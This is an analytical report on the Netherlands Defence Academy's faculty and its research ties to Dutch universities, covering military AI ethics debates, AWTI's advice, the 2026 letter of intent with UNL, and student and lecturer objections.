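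The master's has two profiles, Processes and Systems. Students in Processes use a good deal of mathematics to analyse the risks to operations and maintenance, and must allow for intelligent opponents who adapt. Those in Systems study how to improve manned and unmanned systems and make them robust against battle damage and cyberattacks. Many students bring a problem from their own job. The panel thought the academic setting gave students enough opportunity to learn research skills, but wanted the programme to organise that training more systematically. It was pleased with the theses, though it found them long and wanted students to reflect more clearly on what their work added to science.

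The panel also suggested that the programme add human factors in military decisions to its formal goals. Its members thought that the people who use a technology, and how they make decisions, strongly affect how it works in practice. The helicopter chapter has the same gap, since it explains how to calculate a route but hardly discusses when a tired crew should trust the result.

Jos Schreurs, a retired naval officer on the five-member panel, was a senior project manager at MARIN, a regular research partner of the department.

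In spring 2025 the Ministry, recruiting as Defensie, advertised a lectureship in autonomous systems in Den Helder. The Ministry said that remotely controlled and autonomous systems had developed very quickly and were changing how the armed forces operate. The lecturer would set up teaching and research on the subject under the professor of avionics, build a network inside and outside defence, and eventually become the faculty's main contact for it. Candidates needed a finished or nearly finished doctorate in autonomous systems, robotics or sensor networks, and knowledge of the armed forces was an advantage.

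The lecturer was to turn questions from military colleagues into research projects with TNO, NLR, MARIN and the technical universities, then bring the results back into teaching and military practice. In its English version, the Ministry of Defence calls the lecturer a "technical scientific partner" for officers and civilian staff. Lecturers in the department also supervise colleagues working on doctorates.

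The job was broad for one person. Under the faculty's usual division of time, a lecturer with a 38-hour week has about eleven hours for research, and this one would also teach general courses, coordinate student projects and sit on committees. The first contract was for six months, with the prospect of a permanent post. The Ministry was recruiting for seven technical posts at once, including others in sensors, navigation and cyber. If all seven lecturers divided their time this way, their combined research hours would equal about two full-time posts. This would be a considerable increase for such a small department, but most of the equipment and research capacity would still be at the partner institutes.

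### Ethics and law

The yearbook's legal chapters treat privacy law differently. Ducheine, Pijpers and Pouw described it mainly as an obstacle, arguing that the current legal framework hampers the armed forces when they train and prepare for operations that use information. This problem was behind the Brouwer committee's inquiry into the army's Land Information Manoeuvre Centre. Marten Zwanenburg, the faculty's professor of military law, and Steven van de Put examined biometrics such as fingerprints and iris scans. They argued that the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights can apply when Dutch forces collect such data abroad, and that complying with it during an operation would be very difficult. Both chapters are relevant to AI because models for recognising people or detecting patterns depend on this kind of data.

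Lonneke Peperkamp is professor of military ethics and leadership. She co-wrote an article on whether there is a "European approach" to military ethics education for Ethics and Armed Forces' *Core Issues of European Military Ethics* (2023). Peter Olsthoorn has taught leadership and ethics at the academy for many years, and was an associate professor in both subjects when he wrote *The Ethics of Border Guarding* (2018). An earlier collection, *Ethics and Military Practice*, includes a chapter by Olsthoorn and Marjon Blom-Terhell on loyalty and one by Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken on ethics and technology.

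Olsthoorn and Boshuijzen-van Burken returned to the subject in a study published in October 2026. In *Military Ethics Education For Technology-Immersed Battlefields*, Pluis, Oomen and colleagues (2026) asked whether Dutch ethics education was keeping up with technology and whether it was succeeding in shifting from teaching rules to building character. Rules are clear, and a ban on torture should hold however useful torture might seem. But general rules often do not settle a particular case, and Olsthoorn has argued that stress makes it harder to reflect and choose well. The Dutch armed forces therefore want to add virtue ethics, which treats qualities such as courage as habits that people can acquire through practice.

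The researchers studied the experiences of people who had taken the Trainer Course in Military Ethics, as part of a larger project on the effectiveness of Dutch ethics education. They concluded that teachers should use more practical exercises, such as case studies, because ethics is a skill as well as a body of knowledge. They also concluded that teachers should discuss the tension between following rules and developing character, and keep their lessons more up to date on new technology and its influence on behaviour.

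The study's participants could say whether a course felt useful or dated, but their accounts do not establish whether they made better decisions afterwards. The paper recommends that future research use a larger sample and take measurements before and after the course. The advice on technology is still important for the faculty, whose engineers are developing tools for faster decisions. The officers who will use those tools need practice in questioning them.

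### Can it be irresponsible not to use AI?

Lindelauf and Meerveld from the Data Science Centre approached the ethics of AI from the opposite side. In February 2023, the month of the first REAIM summit, they published *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* with Eric and Marie Postma of Tilburg University. They argued that the debate had concentrated too much on lethal autonomous weapons (Meerveld et al., 2023). Firing a weapon is only one part of a military operation. Before that, staff officers analyse the mission, develop and compare several courses of action, and write orders. AI could help at every step.

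Meerveld and colleagues wanted the debate to cover the whole decision-making process and to weigh better performance alongside the ethical risks. People and machines both have strengths and weaknesses, and a tired planner may overlook a safer route or a civilian building that software would have found. A commander who could have used a reliable tool but chose not to bears some responsibility for the harm it would have prevented.

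This argument is sound, because refusing a technology also has consequences that should be counted. The stronger claim in the title needs evidence that a particular tool improves decisions under real conditions. The helicopter planner is the kind of support the article favours, but the planner's authors had only conjectured that it would help.

The article has had no prominent direct rebuttal. The clearest opposing position comes from the Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE), a NATO-accredited organisation in Utrecht. *Human Oversight in AI-driven defence* (2025) warns against treating AI as just another way to increase efficiency. C2COE wants the armed forces to weigh each step towards automation against their ethical duties and the importance of human judgement. It also asks where people should be able to intervene, and whether a task should be automated at all, even if AI can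 do it.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, since both consider AI essential to modern defence. But Meerveld and colleagues ask people who reject AI to account for the benefits they give up, while C2COE asks those who adopt it to justify every step. A simulator can go a long way towards showing, at little risk, whether AI should be used to plan a route. Mistakes in choosing whom to attack are irreversible, and the relevant tests are much harder to design, so C2COE's caution is the better starting point for such decisions.

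In the epilogue to the faculty's yearbook, historians Henk de Jong and Floribert Baudet discussed Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who tried to manage the Vietnam War with statistics. They argued that such methods often miss what is unique about a war and cannot be counted, and they wanted researchers to combine numbers with historical understanding. Human oversight alone does not solve this problem, since McNamara had full authority over his analysts and still drew the wrong conclusions from the numbers.

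Meerveld and Lindelauf have since given more attention to the circumstances in which the armed forces use AI. Their *Context is Everything* (2025) draws policy lessons from a framework for judging responsibility in context. Such a framework is a more useful basis for policy than a general duty to use AI, because a maintenance model and a target-selection system need very different safeguards.

They wrote the note for the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched at the 2023 summit. The commission's main report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), lists Lindelauf among its expert advisers. The commissioners include Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, two computer scientists who have campaigned against lethal autonomous weapons.

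## Agreements with the universities and the dispute over military research

The faculty's links with civilian universities depend heavily on people who hold posts at both. In 2021 the faculty signed an agreement with Leiden University's security institute, and a year later the faculty's Sebastiaan (Bas) Rietjens received a special chair there. A Dutch society for military science pays for another Leiden chair, in War Studies, according to *Kennisoffensief voor defensie* (2024) by AWTI, the government's advisory council for science, technology and innovation. AWTI noted that funders can pay for such professorships directly, through the academy, or through applied research institutes such as TNO. Lindelauf's chair at Tilburg is an example of funding through the academy, because the faculty's foundation sponsors it.

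The ELSA Lab Defence, the military AI consortium, brings more institutions together. Its research includes early warning systems that analyse text and images to counter disinformation. AWTI welcomed the Ministry's decision to join, but did not mention the faculty. The best evidence of the faculty's involvement is Lindelauf's role in the lab's 2023 doctoral position, though it is unclear whether the faculty itself is a formal partner.

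AWTI also approved of the Ministry's involvement in DILEMA, a programme funded by the research council NWO on building international law and ethics into military AI. Researchers can usually publish work on law and ethics openly. It is harder to agree on terms for research on what a weapon or sensor can do, and the national agreements also had to cover such research.

### The call to mobilise the research system

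In a report dated August 2024 and published in October, AWTI urged the Netherlands to mobilise its whole research system for defence, including universities and colleges that had done little or no military work. European countries keep civilian and military research further apart than the United States, where the defence research agency DARPA funds work at universities. AWTI thought this separation had become an obstacle because armies were adopting so much civilian technology. Drones in Ukraine, for example, needed new software almost every week.

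In 2023 the Ministry spent about €214 million on defence research and innovation, or 1.4% of its budget. Much of the extra money it had begun to invest went to its regular partners TNO, NLR and MARIN. AWTI made four recommendations:

1. Concentrate on a few fields in which the Netherlands can make a difference within NATO and the EU, and draw up a roadmap for each.
2. Leave room for ideas from researchers, companies and military units, and make the Ministry better at putting them to use.
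3. Adapt innovation policy to the defence market, where the state is the only domestic buyer, and open test facilities to small companies.
4. Make mutual agreements with educational and research institutions so that cooperation lasts.

AI falls under the first recommendation. The Ministry had already chosen five priority fields, and one of them, intelligent systems, covers AI, unmanned systems and cyber.

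AWTI described the academy's faculty in only one sentence, as a place for research on military science and military history, which overlooks the engineers in Den Helder and the data scientists in Tilburg. It did interview the dean, Patrick Oonincx, and Theun Baller of the academy's scientific advisory council. The civilian university staff on its interview list all came from Delft and Eindhoven, and the list includes no student organisation. This is a narrow basis for its observation that willingness to do defence research varied widely between institutions and was sometimes absent.

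The fourth recommendation is the most relevant to the faculty's work with universities. Universities value openness and international teams, whereas the Ministry often wants to work only with researchers from NATO countries or to keep the results unpublished. Many institutions had no rules for the ethical questions involved, and AWTI found that some administrators seemed poorly informed about their own researchers' defence work. It proposed a national guideline on ethics, secrecy and confidentiality. A committee of administrators, staff, students and defence employees would write it under an independent chair. Administrators would then decide how far their institution took part in defence research, and researchers could still refuse on principle.

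AWTI also doubted whether four-year doctorates suited many of the Ministry's questions. Doctoral candidates have to prove their competence and publish articles, while the Ministry wants knowledge it can apply, often much sooner. AWTI suggested short "challenges", in which researchers and students from several institutions work on one concrete problem. It also thought a two-year engineering programme might sometimes fit better than a doctorate.

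This is a fair criticism of the Data Science Centre, which relies on four-year doctoral posts in a field where a method can be out of date before the thesis is finished. But the armed forces also need people who can judge whether a new AI tool works, and a doctorate is good training for that. The centre would probably do best with both kinds of project.

### The cabinet's reply

The cabinet endorsed all four recommendations in a letter to parliament of 31 January 2025. Defence minister Brekelmans and state secretary Tuinman wrote that the Ministry of Defence had approved about 30 research proposals with universities since 2022, which they took as a sign of strong demand and willingness on both sides. The figure does not account for researchers who never considered applying, so it is weak evidence of opinion across the universities.

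The ministers wanted a more structured approach. In late 2024 the Ministry had begun talks with universities about one or more framework agreements, which would settle the conditions once so that new projects could start quickly. The academy would act as an intermediary, working with TNO, NLR and MARIN to supply knowledge of the military context and help adapt civilian research for military use. The lectureship in autonomous systems that the Ministry advertised in Den Helder that spring fits this role closely.

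In the letter, the ministers cited data science and AI as an example of technology that the Ministry could not introduce without considering people, organisation, law and ethics. They also acknowledged that the Ministry's capacity to absorb new knowledge was strained, partly because units struggled to free people and equipment for experiments. More university research will not help much if nobody in the armed forces has time to test the results. The ministers did not take up the proposal for a committee in which staff and students would help write the national rules.

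### Network membership of UNL

In March 2026 the faculty became a network member of Universities of the Netherlands (UNL), the association of Dutch research universities. The faculty joined to "gain access to the knowledge and expertise within the UNL networks", according to the foreword of *Onderwijs en onderzoek voor oorlogsvoorbereiding. Waar is het vraagteken?* (Könning and Akkerman, 2026), a critical report on military influence in higher education.

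Such access could be valuable for a faculty with so few researchers. Its other rights as a network member are less clear, including whether it can vote on UNL's positions as a full member would. The new status does not include the right to award doctorates, because an association cannot grant that right.

The membership put the faculty in an unusual position six months later, when the Ministry signed a national agreement with UNL, the association representing the universities. The faculty is part of the Ministry and also belongs to UNL's network.

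### The letter of intent of September 2026

UNL had been working with the Ministry on a "framework agreement" for research, according to *Universities of applied sciences want to teach the army*, an article in the Delft university paper Delta. But on 21 September 2026, UNL's chair, Caspar van den Berg, and state secretary Derk Boswijk signed a letter of intent. Such a letter sets out plans and usually creates few enforceable duties.

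The university administrators had taken time for a series of talks with the Ministry "to learn to speak each other's language", as van den Berg put it in Cursor's *Universities and Ministry of Defense sign letter of intent* (2026). Van den Berg argued that universities had their own interest in defence because they could teach and do independent research only in a free world at peace. He also pointed out that the cooperation went beyond technology, since universities study the effects of war, decision-making in a crisis, and trauma among soldiers after a mission.

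Several universities already had arrangements with the Ministry, and Delft had signed its own letter of intent in April 2025. Van den Berg thought a joint letter would still help, because talks about new projects could get to the point faster. Radboud's magazine Vox reported the main terms in *Universiteiten willen nog meer samenwerken met Defensie* (2026), as did Leiden's magazine Mare in *Defensie en universiteiten werken nog inniger samen*.

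| Matter | Position of UNL and the Ministry | Still open, judging by the press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Researchers and universities choose their own partnerships | How each university decides, and what say its councils have |
| Academic freedom | Freedom and scientific integrity are starting points, and matter to the Ministry too | Who settles a dispute |
| Publication and secrecy | Existing Dutch and European rules on open science, knowledge security and intellectual property apply | Which results of a project the Ministry may keep secret |
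| Money | The universities' current method of calculating costs applies | How much the Ministry will spend |
| Routes | NWO programmes, contracts with universities, or cooperation with the academy | Which projects take which route |

For AI research, the most important gap concerns publication, because open science and knowledge security can conflict. Suppose a doctoral student finds that a small change to an image fools a model the navy uses to recognise ships. Publishing this would help both other researchers and an opponent. The general principles do not settle such a case, and a researcher's freedom to choose a partner no longer offers protection once the contract is signed. The project contract therefore has to establish who may delay or block the article, ideally before the student starts.

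That freedom is also weaker at the faculty, where the Ministry employs the researchers. If more university projects go through the academy, civilian researchers will gain colleagues who know the armed forces well but work for the Ministry, which is also the client. The universities will need to agree on publication terms with the Ministry as carefully for these projects as they would in a direct contract.

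One clause in the letter attracted attention because it barred each party from publishing the letter without the other's consent, unless the law required it. UNL and the Ministry published the letter straight after signing it. Van den Berg told Vox that he did not know exactly why the clause was there, but suspected it was standard Ministry wording of little significance. This is plausible, since the two sides had agreed beforehand to publish. Still, leaving a standard secrecy clause in an agreement that was supposed to protect openness is a poor sign.

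The government's 2026 defence policy paper did not settle the wider conditions either. Education minister Rianne Letschert was still discussing with the defence and economic ministries how research institutions could "better align" with defence research, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Cabinet wants knowledge and innovation for the armed forces*. The annual defence budget was due to rise by €19 billion by 2035, with part of the increase going to research and innovation.

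### The case against closer ties

The national student union LSVb objected to the letter as soon as it appeared. It told Mare that institutions that depend partly on outside money have less freedom to choose their research, and that the money affects which subjects get attention. It also feared that the public would trust science less if the Ministry influenced it.

On 19 November 2026 LSVb and the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel ("Stop the Arms Trade") published Könning and Akkerman's report. Linthorst (2026) reported in *Studenten in actie tegen ‘militarisering’ hoger onderwijs* that LSVb called on students to walk out of class the next day. Seventeen lecturers, including Michiel Bot of Tilburg University, signed the report's foreword. The report gives an example of military ties at each university. Its publishers campaign against these ties and chose the examples to support their case,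 so the examples cannot show how much of the universities' research is military.

UNL and the Ministry had set out their position in September, before the report, so their statements address the same worries but are not replies to it. On money and academic freedom, UNL said that researchers and universities decide for themselves which partnerships to enter. Boswijk praised the universities' independent research and critical thinking. In July, however, when he opened a defence innovation centre on the Delft campus, he had called for breaking down "the walls between Defence and scientists", a phrase the lecturers quote with alarm.

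UNL is right that nobody is formally required to take part, but a university short of money is not entirely free to refuse. VU Amsterdam planned a centre for defence and a resilient society partly to earn additional income, according to Ad Valvas' *VU is creating Center for Defence and Resilient Society*. On a smaller scale, when the CIO office pays for a doctoral project on neural networks at the Data Science Centre, the researchers may be free to reach any conclusion, but the Ministry has influenced the choice of subject.

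#### Are university councils bypassed?

The lecturers' most specific charge is that UNL and the universities' executive boards can agree on closer ties with the armed forces without consulting anyone else, outside the normal oversight of university councils, faculty councils and works councils. In their view, the ethics committees that review outside partnerships are almost as invisible as the decisions themselves. They want a broad debate led by academics and students.

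Events in Leiden support the charge in the case of the national letter. Members of the university council told Mare that nobody had informed them of the letter, and one of the council's parties planned to ask questions. The evidence from individual universities is more mixed. When Leiden's board wanted to make defence one of the university's research themes in late 2025, the council advised against it and withheld its consent. It warned that people might think the university was using defence money to make up for budget cuts. At VU Amsterdam, the councils discussed the planned centre with the executive board, and the student council warned of controversy.

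The dispute is over who makes the choice within a university, so UNL's statement that universities make their own choices does not answer this charge. Luc Sels, the president of Leiden's executive board, made a better argument earlier in 2026, when the council criticised two minors the university was planning with the Ministry. He said that other institutions would offer such courses if Leiden refused, perhaps with less democratic oversight than a civilian university has. This is a good reason for universities to take part, but only if their councils exercise that oversight.

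AWTI's committee would have addressed much of the criticism, because staff and students would have helped write the national rules. The letter of intent instead came from talks between administrators and the Ministry. Each university could still submit its own rules on secrecy and publication to its council before signing new contracts.

#### STEADFAST and the faculty's own professors

Könning and Akkerman's example from Tilburg University is STEADFAST, a project they describe as mini-drones for military decision-making. The subject is close to the work of the Data Science Centre in the same city, but any involvement by the centre is unconfirmed. UNL's general position would cover the project if the Tilburg researchers chose it freely and can publish their results. A university council would need to know whether both conditions are met to judge the project.

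The University of Amsterdam's link to the faculty is certain. The report criticises Brigadier General Paul Ducheine, who took part in a round table on the Defence Readiness Act in September 2026 as a senior research fellow in Amsterdam. According to Hemmer's article *LSVb raises concerns over ‘growing influence of Defence sector’* in the Amsterdam university magazine Folia, LSVb believes he improperly used his academic position to legitimise military interests.

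Ducheine's expertise is relevant to such a law, and a general can give sound legal advice. The objection is strongest if the audience knew only his civilian title, because people expect a university researcher to be more independent than an officer. The faculty's professors could avoid much of this criticism by always stating both posts and who pays for each.

#### Questions in parliament

The dispute reached parliament on 20 November 2026, the day after the report came out, when Socialist Party member Beckerman put written questions to the education minister about an article on LSVb's concerns. In *Het artikel 'De band tussen universiteiten en defensie wordt steeds hechter'*, Beckerman (2026) asked whether the minister agreed that institutions should be able to hold a fundamental discussion about such cooperation. Ministers normally have three weeks to answer, so the reply was due by about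 11 December.
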